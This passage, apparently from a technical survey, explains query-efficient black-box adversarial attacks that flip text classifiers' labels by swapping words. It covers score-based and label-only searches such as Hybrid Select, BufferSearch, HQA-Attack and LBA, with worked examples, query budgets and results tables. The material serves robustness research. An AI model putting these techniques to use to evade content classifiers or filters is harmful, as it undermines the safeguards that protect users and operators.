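| 6 | are charming | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 7 | are | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 8 | charming | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The search finds "charming" in 8 queries instead of 20, but "charming" may not be the most influential word. Deleting only "hardly" leaves "the pace is dull", which might lower the score to 0.30, a drop of 0.50. The search missed this because query 3 removed "hardly" and "dull" together, and their effects on the score largely cancel. Deleting words one at a time would have found "hardly".

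Interchangeable words cause a different problem. If a review calls a film both "charming" and "delightful", deleting either word may barely change the score because the other still supports the positive label, so deleting words one at a time underrates both. Halving detects the pair while both words are in the same half, but once a split separates them, deleting either half may barely change the score.

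Ghosh and Rusert compared the two rankings on 1,000 texts per dataset. In 255 of the AG News texts and 583 of the IMDB texts, the top word from one-by-one deletion was not among the first ten words found by halving. Halving needed 57 queries to find ten words in an IMDB review, compared with 231 for deletion. On AG News, halving needed 36 and deletion 40.

The method saves fewer queries as the attack needs to change more words. It stores its earlier scores, so later words take fewer queries than the first, but ranking all 20 words in the example would take 38 queries, almost twice as many as deletion. Full attacks show the same trade-off. The table gives results against BERT with at most 15 changed words, with success rates calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack.

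| Dataset | Queries, deletion | Queries, halving | Success, deletion | Success, halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 222 | 150 | 53% | 47% |
| IMDB | 317 | 173 | 44% | 28% |
| AG News | 125 | 127 | 37% | 35% |

On IMDB, halving used 45% fewer queries but had over a third fewer successes. When Ghosh and Rusert removed the limit on changed words and attacked DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, halving needed more queries per IMDB text than deletion did (526 versus 407).

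*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) combines the two approaches. Hybrid Select splits the text into N parts, keeps the most influential one, and repeats until that part is shorter than a tenth of the text. It then ranks the remaining words by deleting them one at a time. With N = 3, nine queries narrow a 215-word review to 72, 24 and then 8 words, and ranking those 8 words takes eight more. Another version starts by splitting the text into sentences, which keeps phrases such as "hardly dull" together during the early splits. Dynamic Select chooses N based on the text's length, using the values that needed the fewest queries on a separate set of texts.

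The headline reduction of about 25% in queries is relative to BinarySelect. Against DistilBERT on IMDB, the sentence version used 362 queries per successful attack and BinarySelect used 484. Plain deletion, the standard method, used 425, so the reduction relative to it was 15%. On Rotten Tomatoes, whose reviews average 20 words, Hybrid Select reduced the count from 50 to 38. The gains vary by classifier. With Llama 3 on IMDB, the best version used only 3% fewer queries, and with GPT-2 on Yelp, plain deletion used fewer queries than every hybrid.

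### Reusing earlier replies

Since replacement takes most of the queries, *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps TextFooler's ranking but tries fewer candidates. The attack records how much each replacement lowered the correct label's score in earlier texts. If replacing "film" with "movie" has rarely lowered that score in positive reviews, the attack can skip that replacement when "film" appears in another positive review.

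The attack sorts a word's known candidates by their average past drop and takes the one 30% of the way down the list as a benchmark, or pivot. It then compares each candidate c with the pivot p using Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of results to have different variances:

t = (mean drop of c − mean drop of p) / √(s_c²/n_c + s_p²/n_p)

Here s² is the variance of the past drops and n is their number. The attack queries c only if t is large enough to be evidence that c works better than the pivot. Lv and colleagues set the significance level at 0.3, much more lenient than the usual 0.05. Suppose that c lowered the score by 0.07 on average in eight texts, with a standard deviation of 0.06, while the pivot lowered it by 0.05 in six texts, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Then t is about 0.75. This is above the cutoff of about 0.54 for the 0.3 level, so the attack queries c, which it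 would not do at the 0.05 level.

For words with a history, the attack queries at most about 30% of the candidates, or 15 out of 50. For new words, it still queries every candidate. Across nine combinations of dataset and classifier, BufferSearch used 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler on average. Against BERT on MR, the count fell from 145 to 86, while accuracy after the attack rose only from 9.5% to 10.5%. Excluding the 20 ranking queries, the number of replacement queries fell by almost half.

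The saving depends on how many texts the tester attacks, because there is no history to use for the first ones. Lv and colleagues found only a slight improvement when they increased the history from 1,000 texts to 10,000. A tester with 50 texts would probably save much less than a third.

### Modelling the scores

TextFooler fixes its order before trying any replacement and changes each word at most once. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, use Bayesian optimisation instead, which updates its estimate of every position after each batch of replies. The attack tries to maximise the margin

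g(x′) = highest score of any wrong label − score of the correct label

where the scores are logits. The label flips once g reaches zero.

The attack fits a surrogate function to the replies received so far. This is a statistical model of g for one text, unlike a surrogate model, which is a whole classifier that stands in for the tested one. Lee and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted margin μ for each untested text and a standard deviation σ for the uncertainty. Its predictions depend on how similar two texts are:

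K(x₁, x₂) = s² Π exp(−1[wᵢ differs] / βᵢ)

The constant s² sets the overall scale, and the product runs over all word positions. Position i contributes a factor of 1 if the two texts have the same word there and exp(−1/βᵢ) if they don't. With β = 10 the second factor is 0.90, so changing that word should hardly affect the margin. With β = 0.5 it is 0.14, so the reply for one word does little to predict the reply for its replacement. The attack estimates the β values from the replies and so gets an importance ranking that improves as the search proceeds.

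An acquisition rule then decides what to query. Lee and colleagues use expected improvement, the average amount by which a text should beat the best margin found so far, g*:

EI = E[max(g(x′) − g*, 0)]

Suppose the best margin so far is −0.4. Text A has a predicted margin of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and text B has a predicted margin of −0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A has the higher predicted margin, but its expected improvement is only 0.0004 because it is almost certain not to beat −0.4. B's expected improvement is 0.079, so the attack queries B.

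This becomes difficult for long texts, which have many positions to learn about. The attack therefore divides a text into blocks of consecutive words and searches one block at a time, starting with the block whose deletion changes the margin most. With blocks of 40 words, an average IMDB review has six blocks, so ranking them takes six deletions, compared with TextFooler's 215. The attack also fits the surrogate function to a limited, varied sample of past replies, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of replies used.

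The table compares the method with TextFooler, using the same candidate sets and BERT as the tested classifier.

| Dataset | Queries, TextFooler | Queries, Bayesian | Success, TextFooler | Success, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 115 | 67 | 89.2% | 95.7% |
| AG News | 346 | 154 | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| Yelp | 461 | 319 | 93.5% | 99.8% |
| IMDB | 712 | 339 | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Unlike halving, this approach both saved queries and raised the success rate. It also used fewer queries than the hashing attack on IMDB (413 versus 770).

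These totals include a final stage in which the attack tries to flip the label with fewer changed words. With WordNet synonyms on MR, the attack averaged 25 queries without this stage and 94 with it. A tester with a budget of 50 could skip the final stage, but many successes might then exceed the limit on changed words. Even with the final stage, the attack changed 16.9% of the words on MR in the TextFooler comparison, well above a limit of 10%.

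### Searching with a population

Population searches keep many altered versions of the text. In the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues, the more a version lowers the correct label's score, the more likely it is to become a parent. Each new version combines words from two parents, and the attack then picks a random word in it and tries candidate replacements for that word. Singh and colleagues use GloVe vectors to suggest replacements, so their search needs to guard against the antonyms that GloVe places close together.

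*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) combines candidate words from HowNet with particle swarm optimisation. The search keeps a group of modified texts, and each one copies some words from the best version in its own history and the best found by the whole group.

Both methods need many queries because every member of the population needs its own. With 60 members and 50 candidates per word, the genetic search can use 3,000 queries on its first population and about as many on each new generation. The particle swarm searches every position for every member, so one round on a 20-word text could take 60 × 20 × 50 = 60,000 queries. Strict filters and early successes reduce these numbers considerably.

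Yoo and colleagues compared these searches and two others, using the same candidates and filters for all of them. Full greedy search tries every replacement at every position, keeps the best one and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps several texts in each round, and Yoo and colleagues kept eight. The table shows their results against BERT with WordNet synonyms. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

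| Search | Success, MR | Queries, MR | Success, Yelp | Queries, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion ranking | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Full greedy | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam of eight | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

On short texts, the population searches did no better than beam search, which used far fewer queries. Full greedy search is also practical there, at 69 queries. On long Yelp reviews, the particle swarm found adversarial examples that every other search missed. Its success rate was more than 20 points higher than that of deletion ranking, but it used about 120 times as many queries.

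In the tests on Yelp, the genetic search changed 6.7% of words, fewer than deletion ranking (9.4%) but more than full greedy search (4.8%) and beam search (4.5%). Alzantot and colleagues had expected searching with a population to find examples with fewer changes. The particle swarm, which also uses a population, changed 9.7%, so its advantage in success rate might shrink under a strict limit on changed words.

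When the candidate sets are large, Bayesian optimisation can match the particle swarm's success rate with far fewer queries. Lee and colleagues ran both with HowNet candidates against BERT on MR, and both succeeded on 90.9% of texts. The particle swarm used 6,299 queries per text, and the Bayesian search used 403. On IMDB both succeeded on every text, with 113,343 queries for the particle swarm and 352 for the Bayesian search.

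## Searching with labels only, from a heavily changed text back to the original

Label-only feedback hides the small changes in score that guide the searches in the previous section. Maheshwary and colleagues write the tester's objective as

maximise Sim(x, x′) + δ(x′), where δ(x′) = 0 if f(x′) ≠ y and −∞ otherwise

The second term is −∞ for every text that keeps the correct label and 0 for every text whose label flips. So if two altered texts both keep the correct label, the attacker can't tell from the classifier's replies which one is closer to flipping.

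Replies to texts near the original also carry little information. If one altered text in a hundred flips the label, the reply to a random one carries about 0.08 bits on average, because the tester could nearly always have guessed it. If half of them flip it, each reply carries a full bit. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the tester can learn more by starting from a text that already flips the label. Replacing a few of its words often brings the correct label back, so the replies vary and show which words matter.

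Most label-only attacks replace words at random until the classifier's label changes, however poor the text becomes. They then make the text more similar to the original while keeping the label wrong.

### Random replacement and restoring

The random start picks a position, swaps the word for one of its 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours with the same part of speech, and queries the classifier after each swap. Maheshwary and colleagues' version stops once 30% of the words have changed. Later versions seem to continue past this limit, since the starting texts in one test of HQA-Attack on MR differed from the originals in 39.2% of their words.

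The table follows an invented 12-word review: "A warm, funny film with a great cast and a clever script." The replies are also invented.

| Query | Change | Reply | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | positive | 0 |
| 2 | "funny" to "comical" | positive | 1 |
| 3 | "cast" to "troupe" | positive | 2 |
| 4 | "great" to "large" | positive | 3 |
| 5 | "clever" to "crafty" | positive | 4 |
| 6 | "warm" to "heated" | negative | 5 |
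| 7 | restore "warm" only | positive | 4 |
| 8 | restore "great" only | positive | 4 |
| 9 | restore "funny" only | negative | 4 |
| 10 | restore "cast" only | negative | 4 |
| 11 | restore "clever" only | negative | 4 |
| 12 | restore "funny" and "cast" | positive | 3 |

After query 6, the text reads "A heated, comical film with a large troupe and a crafty script", with 42% of its words changed. Queries 7 to 11 each restore one of the five changed words, and three of these restorations keep the flip. The attack sorts those three words by how similar the restored text is to the original, which takes no queries. It then restores them one after another until the flip is lost. If the order is "funny", "cast", "clever", then query 9 has already shown that restoring "funny" keeps the flip, and query 12 shows that also restoring "cast" loses it.

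The attack stops there with four changed words, or 33%, without testing whether "funny" and "clever" could be restored at the same time. Setting ρ = 0.1 allows only one change in a text of this length, so the example would still count as a failure.

In the genetic attack of Maheshwary and colleagues, restoring original words accounts for most of the reduction in changed words, about 83% on IMDB and 76% on SNLI. Against BERT on IMDB, the random start changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring reduced this to 6.0%, and the genetic search that followed reduced it to 3.1%. On SNLI, the three figures were 34.6%, 21.0% and 16.7%.

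### Finding better replacements

The substitutions that remain after the attacks restore some of the original words are harder to undo, so the attacks look for replacements closer in meaning to the originals. The attacks differ mainly in how they choose which synonyms to query.

**Genetic search.** The attack of Maheshwary and colleagues keeps a population of about 30 texts that flip the label. Like the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues, it combines words from pairs of parents, but it favours parents that are more similar to the original instead of those with better scores. In each new text, the attack tries to restore one changed word. If the label is then no longer wrong, it queries the classifier with every synonym of that word and keeps the text most similar to the original that still gets the wrong label.

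One such step can take 51 queries, so a generation of 30 texts could use about 1,500. The experiments limited the number of generations to 100 but set no query budget. Under those conditions, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy on MR to 7.4% while changing 10.7% of the words. TextFooler lowered it to 11.5% while changing 16.7%.

**TextHoaxer.** Ye and colleagues avoid the cost of a population by improving a single text. TextHoaxer records its changes in a perturbation matrix P with one row per word. Row pᵢ is the vector of the replacement minus the vector of the original word, so an unchanged word has a row of zeros. The attack tries to minimise

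L(P) = −λ₁ Sim(x, x′) + λ₂ Σ ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃ Σ |γᵢ|

where γᵢ is the magnitude of row i, λ₁ is 1, and λ₂ and λ₃ are both 0.1. The second term favours replacements close to the original words, and the third pushes whole rows to zero, which restores the original words.

To estimate a slope, TextHoaxer adds a random step βU to P and finds the synonyms nearest to the resulting vectors. It inserts them into the original text, largest change first, until the label flips. If the new text has a similarity of 0.76, the current one has 0.80, and β = 0.5, the estimated slope for word i is −(0.76 − 0.80)/0.5 × uᵢ = 0.08uᵢ, where uᵢ is the random direction for that word. The attack therefore moves pᵢ in the direction opposite to uᵢ. The slope comes entirely from the sentence encoder, and the classifier's label only determines which texts are acceptable.

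With 1,000 queries against BERT on MR, TextHoaxer's texts averaged 67.3% similarity, compared with 62.5% for the genetic attack. Human readers who ranked the outputs of six attacks by similarity gave these two attacks the same average rank, 3.39.

**LeapAttack.** A random direction may lead to only some of the available synonyms, as Ye, Chen and colleagues, in *LeapAttack*, point out. Their attack instead samples k actual synonyms for each changed word and queries the classifier with each one. It records μ = 1 if the label stays flipped and μ = −1 if it doesn't, then estimates the direction

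g = (1/(k − 1)) Σ (μₗ − μ̄) dₗ

where dₗ is the vector from the current word to synonym l, and μ̄ is the average of the recorded values. The attack chooses the synonym whose direction from the current word makes the smallest angle with g.

If three of four synonyms keep the flip, μ̄ is 0.5. Those three each get a weight of 0.5 and the fourth gets −1.5, so g points mainly away from the fourth. If all four keep the flip, every weight is zero and the queries give no direction. LeapAttack therefore restores words first to bring the text closer to the boundary between labels, where replies are more likely to be mixed. Unlike TextHoaxer's slope, g points towards a more secure wrong label. Similarity can improve only later, when the extra margin allows the attack to restore more words.

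*SSPAttack*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, chooses synonyms without using a slope. For each changed word, it queries five random synonyms and, among those that keep the label flipped, takes the one closest to the original word as an anchor. It then considers only synonyms that are at least as close to the anchor as to the original word. It queries these starting with the closest to the original word and takes the first one that keeps the label flipped.

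TextHacker uses the labels returned after earlier edits to choose later ones. It keeps a weight, initially zero, for every candidate word at every position. Each step edits up to five of the changed words, either restoring the original or trying another candidate. If the label stays flipped, the new word's weight rises by 0.5 and the old word's falls by 1, so the position's total falls by 0.5. If the flip is lost, the new word's weight falls by 0.5 and the old word's rises by 1, so the total rises by 0.5. The attack is more likely to edit positions with low totals, so it gradually stops editing the words that keep the label flipped.

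In tests against BERT on IMDB with 2,000 queries, TextHacker changed 3.4% of the words with the weight table and 6.2% without it. Its average similarity was 82.3%, lower than TextHoaxer's 85.8%, because it minimises the number of changed words and does not use a sentence encoder. This also makes it faster. On Amazon's sentiment service, it took 5.7 minutes per text compared with TextHoaxer's 9.3, although Yu and colleagues tested only 20 texts.

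### HQA-Attack

HQA-Attack changes both the restoring step and the search for replacements. It recalculates the similarities after restoring each word instead of fixing the order once. In each round, it tries the remaining changed words in order, starting with the one whose restoration would raise similarity most, and keeps the first restoration that leaves the text misclassified. It stops when no remaining word can be restored without losing the misclassification.

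On the invented review, suppose the order in every round is "warm", "great", "funny", "cast", "clever". HQA-Attack would start from the text found by query 6 and proceed as follows:

1. "Warm" and "great" fail, and "funny" goes back (3 queries).
2. "Warm", "great" and "cast" fail, and "clever" goes back (4 queries).
3. "Warm", "great" and "cast" fail, so restoring ends (3 queries).

The search now takes 16 queries instead of 12, but it leaves only three words changed instead of four. Half of the ten restoring queries retest a word that failed in an earlier round. A tester could skip these retests, since a word needed to keep the flip is probably still needed after other original words are restored. Skipping them could miss exceptions.

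In the worst case, each round succeeds only on the last word it tries, so with m changed words, restoring takes m + (m − 1) + … + 1 = m(m + 1)/2 queries. If the random start changed every word in a text of length n, the number of queries grows with n². For an average MR text with 8 changed words, the maximum is 36 queries. In Liu and colleagues' tests on WordCNN, the random start changed 31% of the words in IMDB reviews, or about 67 words in an average review. This gives a maximum of 2,278 queries, more than twice their budget of 1,000.

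Liu and colleagues also put the new restoring step into LeapAttack. Against WordCNN on AG News, this raised LeapAttack's average similarity from 72.0% to 74.8% and lowered its share of changed words from 12.8% to 12.0%.

**Choosing the order.** After restoring, HQA-Attack draws the changed words in a random order that slightly favours those whose replacements are already close. If dᵢ is 1 minus the cosine between the original word's vector and the replacement's, the probability of choosing word i is

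pᵢ = (2 − dᵢ) / Σ (2 − dⱼ)

With two changed words at distances of 0.2 and 0.6, the probabilities are 56% and 44%.

For each word in turn, the attack samples five synonyms and queries the classifier with each one. Of the synonyms that keep the label flipped, it picks the one that makes the text most similar to the original. This transition word is the starting point for a more directed search.

**Estimating the update direction.** The attack then samples five synonyms of the transition word and calculates the text's similarity with each one, without querying the classifier. If s̄ is the similarity with the transition word and sⱼ the similarity with sample j, the direction is

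u = Σ αⱼ (vⱼ − v̄), where αⱼ = (sⱼ − s̄) / Σ |sₗ − s̄|

Here vⱼ and v̄ are the word vectors of the sample and the transition word. In a simplified case with three samples, if s̄ is 0.80 and the samples score 0.86, 0.78 and 0.80, their weights are 0.75, −0.25 and 0, so the direction points mostly towards the first sample and slightly away from the second.

**Updating the text.** HQA-Attack looks for the synonym of the original word that lies closest to this direction from the transition word and keeps the label flipped. It collects such replacements for all the changed words, goes back to the original text, and inserts them one at a time until the label flips, so the new text may need fewer changes than the previous one. The attack repeats the whole procedure and returns the most similar adversarial text it found.

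With 50 candidates per word, sampling and updating can take up to 55 queries for each changed word, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of changed words. Estimating the direction more precisely seems to make little difference. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of samples from 5 to 15 in tests on WordLSTM, the average similarity changed by no more than 0.3 points on any dataset.

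Their ablation study shows how much each step contributes against WordCNN with 1,000 queries.

| Version | Similarity, MR | Words changed, MR | Similarity, Yelp | Words changed, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random start only | 18.2% | 39.2% | 18.3% | 38.6% |
| no restoring step | 74.4% | 12.6% | 71.6% | 19.3% |
| no directed replacement | 74.2% | 11.7% | 85.2% | 7.9% |
| full HQA-Attack | 75.1% | 11.2% | 87.8% | 6.3% |

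On MR, removing either the restoring step or the directed search lowered similarity by less than a point. The two steps overlap, since rebuilding the text from the original also removes changes. The version without the restoring step may also have kept an initial clean-up that removes unnecessary replacements. On the longer Yelp reviews, restoring mattered far more than the directed search.

Against BERT with the same budget, HQA-Attack produced better texts than the three attacks it was compared with.

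| Attack | Similarity, MR | Words changed, MR | Similarity, AG News | Words changed, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 62.5% | 14.5% | 60.5% | 17.8% |
| TextHoaxer | 67.3% | 11.9% | 63.2% | 15.8% |
| LeapAttack | 61.6% | 14.6% | 62.6% | 16.1% |
| HQA-Attack | 74.2% | 11.1% | 73.8% | 11.0% |

This comparison omits SSPAttack, although the SSPAttack and HQA-Attack papers share most of their authors. The SSPAttack paper reports a similarity of 73.5% on MR with 10.6% of the words changed, and 73.4% on AG News with 10.1% changed. HQA-Attack's advantage over SSPAttack is therefore uncertain. The genetic attack has different scores in the two papers, so the settings may have differed.

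### LBA

Guo and colleagues argue that earlier attacks are too greedy, because they settle one position before moving to the next and miss combinations that need several positions to change together. Their attack, LBA, can revisit any position that the random start changed. At each step, it picks one of these positions at random, draws a random synonym, and decides whether to query the new text x′. Rejected texts use no queries, so LBA can examine many more texts than it can query.

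The decision depends on a target function, π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x). Q is the weighted score for similarity, changed words, grammar and perplexity described earlier. A measures how often the position just changed, j, has been involved in flips:

A(x′) = exp(f(j)) / Σ exp(f(t))

where f(j) counts the times position j appeared among the changes that flipped the label. LBA compares the new text with the current one, x*, by calculating

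α = min(1, π(x′) g(x* | x′) / [π(x*) g(x′ | x*)])

where the g terms depend on the two texts' similarity to the original. It then draws a random number between 0 and β and queries x′ if α is larger. If the reply shows a flip, LBA tries to restore more original words and updates its counts.

Suppose the position changed in x′ has one fewer flip than the position last changed in x*. The ratio of the A terms is then e⁻¹, or 0.37. If Q rises from 0.60 to 0.66 and similarity from 0.80 to 0.84, α is about 0.39. With β = 1, LBA would query x′ about 39% of the time.

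The counts help LBA choose texts to query that are more likely to flip the label. Adding them to Q raised the share of queried texts that did so from 21.8% to 28.8%.

The table gives the results against BERT. "Next best" is whichever of the other four label-only attacks changed the fewest words.

| Dataset | Queries | Success, label-only | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, next best | Success, TextFooler | Words changed, TextFooler |
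|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| MR | 100 | 93.6% | 12.4% | 16.2% | 51.9% | 13.9% |
| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 14.4% | 73.2% | 14.9% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 16.1% | 6.3% |
| AG News | 200 | 86.0% | 13.7% | 18.1% | 36.2% | 10.2% |
| AG News | 300 | 87.7% | 12.7% | 14.9% | 55.9% | 14.4% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% | 32.2% | 7.7% |
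| Yelp | 400 | 99.4% | 7.3% | 13.7% | 63.0% | 8.0% |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 6.6% | 11.3% | 80.1% | 8.3% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% | 40.3% | 3.1% |
| IMDB | 700 | 88.8% | 3.9% | 10.0% | 66.0% | 4.5% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7% | 8.8% | 75.0% | 5.4% |

LBA's advantage is largest when queries are scarce. On MR, it changed fewer words with 50 queries than any other label-only attack did with 150. At the smallest budgets, it changed on average about half as many words as the next best attack, a slightly smaller reduction than the 56% Guo and colleagues report. At 150 queries on MR, its average similarity was practically the same as HQA-Attack's (both 0.874). Human readers and GPT-4o also assigned the original label to LBA's texts more often than to the other label-only attacks' texts.

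The gap on long texts may be partly due to how the other attacks were run. With 1,000 queries on IMDB, HQA-Attack changed 10.1% of the words in these tests but only 3.6% in Liu and colleagues' tests, about the same as LBA.

Label-only attacks succeed more often than TextFooler, which uses scores. TextBugger, another score-based attack, did better than TextFooler with 50 queries on MR but still succeeded on only 32.6% of texts. The difference comes from the attacks' rules rather than from the scores, which a tester can always ignore to run a label-only attack. A random start may change as many words as it needs, while TextFooler spends queries on ranking words and rejects replacements that fail its similarity filter. Even after LBA's improvements, the average MR text had more than 10% of its words changed, so many successes would fail a limit of ρ = 0.1.

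### Testing the argument for LBA

The acceptance rule comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution π. Here g(x′ | x*) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x*. The g terms correct for uneven proposals. If the procedure proposes a move twice as often as its reverse, the rule halves the ratio for that move. Over a long run, the procedure visits each text in proportion to its probability under π. Guo and colleagues state that this guarantee applies to LBA, but their formulas don't support that.

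LBA draws both the position and the synonym uniformly. If each position has a fixed list of synonyms, a move and its reverse are equally likely, and the g terms should cancel. In the printed formula, their ratio is instead

g(x* | x′) / g(x′ | x*) = exp(Sim(x*, x) − Sim(x′, x))

This makes LBA less likely to accept a text that is more similar to the original. With a fixed π, the procedure would still converge, but to π multiplied by exp(−Sim), which favours less similar texts. For example, suppose the current text has Q = 0.60 and a candidate differs only in having a similarity 0.04 higher. Similarity has a weight of 0.25 in Q, so Q rises by 0.01, or 1.7%, but the g ratio falls by 3.9%, which makes the more similar text slightly less likely to be accepted. The term's stated purpose is to guide the search towards coherent texts, so the formula may have its two parts in the wrong order.

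The target also changes during the search. Every flip updates the counts, and each additional flip at a position multiplies its weight relative to the others by e (about 2.7), however long the search has run. A position with five more flips than another has about 148 times its weight. The same text can also have different values of π depending on how the search reached it, because A uses the position changed last and the grammar score uses the current text for comparison.

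The usual rule sets β = 1, but the paper gives no value. A larger β only makes the search accept fewer moves, while a smaller one breaks the balance between moves and their reverses. Restoring words after a flip adds moves that the acceptance rule doesn't cover. Even without these problems, a long-run guarantee would be of little use for a search that stops after 50 queries.

The argument about greedy search is also overstated. LBA can't change a position that the random start left unchanged, so it covers only some of the possible combinations. The genetic attack can already revisit a changed position up to 25 times, and HQA-Attack repeats its whole procedure. LBA is more distinctive in using past flips, and quality scores that require no queries, to choose which texts to query. The measured results support this as a practical search method, whether or not it samples from the intended distribution.

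The probable sign error in the perplexity term, mentioned earlier, needs checking before anyone reproduces the paper. The tuning results suggest that the code rewards fluent texts, contrary to the printed formula. When Guo and colleagues raised the weights on grammar and perplexity to 0.40 each, average perplexity fell from 207 to 189. The change in the grammar weight could explain part of this drop, so the evidence for a misprint is strong but indirect.

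The other problem is in the ablation study, which the paper describes as using 100 queries on MR. The row for full LBA matches the main results for 50 queries, with 14.03% of words changed, a similarity of 0.8477 and a perplexity of 209.33. The main results for 100 queries are 12.41%, 0.8691 and 207.07. Using Q alone changed 16.57% of the words, so adding the counts reduced the share of words changed by about 2.5 percentage points if all rows used 50 queries, or about 4.2 points if only the LBA row came from the wrong budget.

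### Why the success rates are identical

As in the TextHoaxer tests, all label-only attacks in the LBA table have the same success rate for a given dataset and budget because they share a random start. An attack ends if the start fails, and otherwise its later steps accept only texts that the classifier still mislabels. The success rate rises with the budget because some random starts need more queries than the smallest budget allows.

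Ye and colleagues say that the random start in LeapAttack guarantees the upper bound on the success rate. This holds only for attacks that share that start, since a different search might succeed where the random start fails.

Starting all the attacks from the same changed texts makes comparisons of text quality fairer, because their results are averaged over the same texts and an attack can't look better by succeeding only on easy ones. By contrast, TextFooler's average of 3.1% of words changed on IMDB with 400 queries covers only the 40.3% of texts where it succeeded.

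Success rates differ between attacks once the final text has to meet a limit. Yu and colleagues counted a success only if fewer than 25% of the words had changed, and allowed just four synonyms per word. Against BERT on IMDB, the genetic attack then succeeded on 77.0% of texts, TextHoaxer on 78.8% and TextHacker on 81.5%. Chen and colleagues set stricter limits on both similarity and changed words, and found that attacks succeeded on partly different texts.

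The main drawback of starting far from the original is that a tester with a small query budget may flip the label within a few queries, then run out before the text is acceptably close to the original. Liang and colleagues call this approach "outside-in" and argue that it wastes queries on searching a large space and repairing the text afterwards.

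## Searching with labels only from the original text, and combining attacks

The opposite approach starts from the original text and changes as few words as possible, so any successful example is already close to the original and needs no repair. Choosing which words to change is difficult because deleting them one at a time rarely changes the label. The tester can mask several words at once to get more informative replies, or use another model to learn which words matter.

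Liang and colleagues call this approach "inside-out" and present it as new, but *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had already drawn the same contrast. Yu and colleagues mention TextDecepter, a 2020 attack that finds the most significant sentence and then the critical word in it.

### LimeAttack and VIWHard

LimeAttack ranks words with LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction of a black-box model. For a text of n words, it creates n variants with randomly chosen words masked, queries the classifier with each one, and fits a linear model to the replies:

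g = θ₀ + Σ θᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if the variant keeps word i and 0 if it masks that word, and g estimates whether the label stays the same. A large θᵢ means the label tends to stay the same when word i is present.

Suppose we make 20 variants of a 20-word review, 10 that keep "charming" and 10 that mask it. If the label stays positive in 9 of the variants that keep the word and 4 of those that mask it, the weight for "charming" is about 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. With groups this small, a word with no influence could easily get a weight of 0.2 by chance. The model also has 21 unknowns and only 20 replies, so it needs a penalty on non-zero weights to give a unique answer. If all 20 variants keep the label, every weight is zero and the words can't be ranked.

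LIME normally gives more weight to variants close to the original, but the printed formula weights all variants almost equally. It uses exp(−d²/σ²) with σ = 25, where d is a cosine and can't exceed 1, so all the weights lie between 0.998 and 1 unless the code puts d on a larger scale.

After the ranking, the attack tries up to 50 synonyms for the top-ranked word. If none flips the label, a beam search keeps about ten of the new texts and moves to the next word. It keeps a mixture of the most similar texts, the least similar and some random ones. On MR with 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 39.3% of texts with this mixture, compared with 35.8% when the beam kept only the most similar ones.

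With a budget of 100 queries, ranking the words in a 20-word text leaves 80, enough to try one word's synonyms and some of a second word's. LimeAttack's successful attacks against BERT on MR changed 5.9% of the words, or about one word per text.

Zhu and colleagues allowed each attack 100 queries and let it change at most 10% of the words. LimeAttack succeeded on 29.2% of MR texts against BERT, and the four attacks that start from a heavily changed text succeeded on 26.5% to 27.0%. The word ranking made a larger difference. With 1,000 queries on MR, replacing it with a random order lowered LimeAttack's success rate from 39.3% to 30.1%.

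Without a query limit, LimeAttack did about as well as TextFooler against BERT on MR (47.6% versus 46.5%) but used 821 queries per text instead of 51. The difference gives a rough idea of how many fewer queries a search of this kind needs when it can see the classifier's scores.

The ranking takes one query per word, which is a problem for long texts. An average Yahoo text would need 151 queries for the ranking alone, so LimeAttack's successes on Yahoo with a budget of 100 queries must come from shorter texts or from tests with fewer variants.

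VIWHard (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses no queries to rank words. Instead, it trains a discriminator on a surrogate model to pick out important words. A masked language model then suggests replacements that fit the context, and a genetic algorithm searches among them. This leaves the whole query budget for testing replacements, but the ranking is only useful if the tested classifier relies on the same words as the surrogate. When Liang and colleagues tested both attacks against BERT with 100 queries, VIWHard beat LimeAttack on Yelp (8.2% versus 7.2%) and Yahoo (39.0% versus 36.6%), where ranking takes many queries, but did worse on MR (36.3% versus 40.1%).

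### PivotAttack

Both of these methods score words one at a time. PivotAttack, by Liang and colleagues, instead looks for a small group of words that together hold the label in place, which they call a pivot set. They measure a set S by its retention precision:

p_S = P(f(z) = f(x))

where z is a random variant of the text x that keeps every word in S and masks some of the others. If p_S is 0.9, the label survives in nine out of ten such variants. The attack proceeds as follows:

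1. **Discard hopeless texts.** The attack queries five variants with random words masked and no words protected. If the label is very stable, it gives up on the text.
2. **Build the pivot set.** Starting with no words, it adds the word that gives the highest estimated retention precision, and repeats this until p_S reaches 0.85 or the search has used 80% of the budget.
3. **Substitute.** For each pivot word, it takes the 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours and chooses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original.
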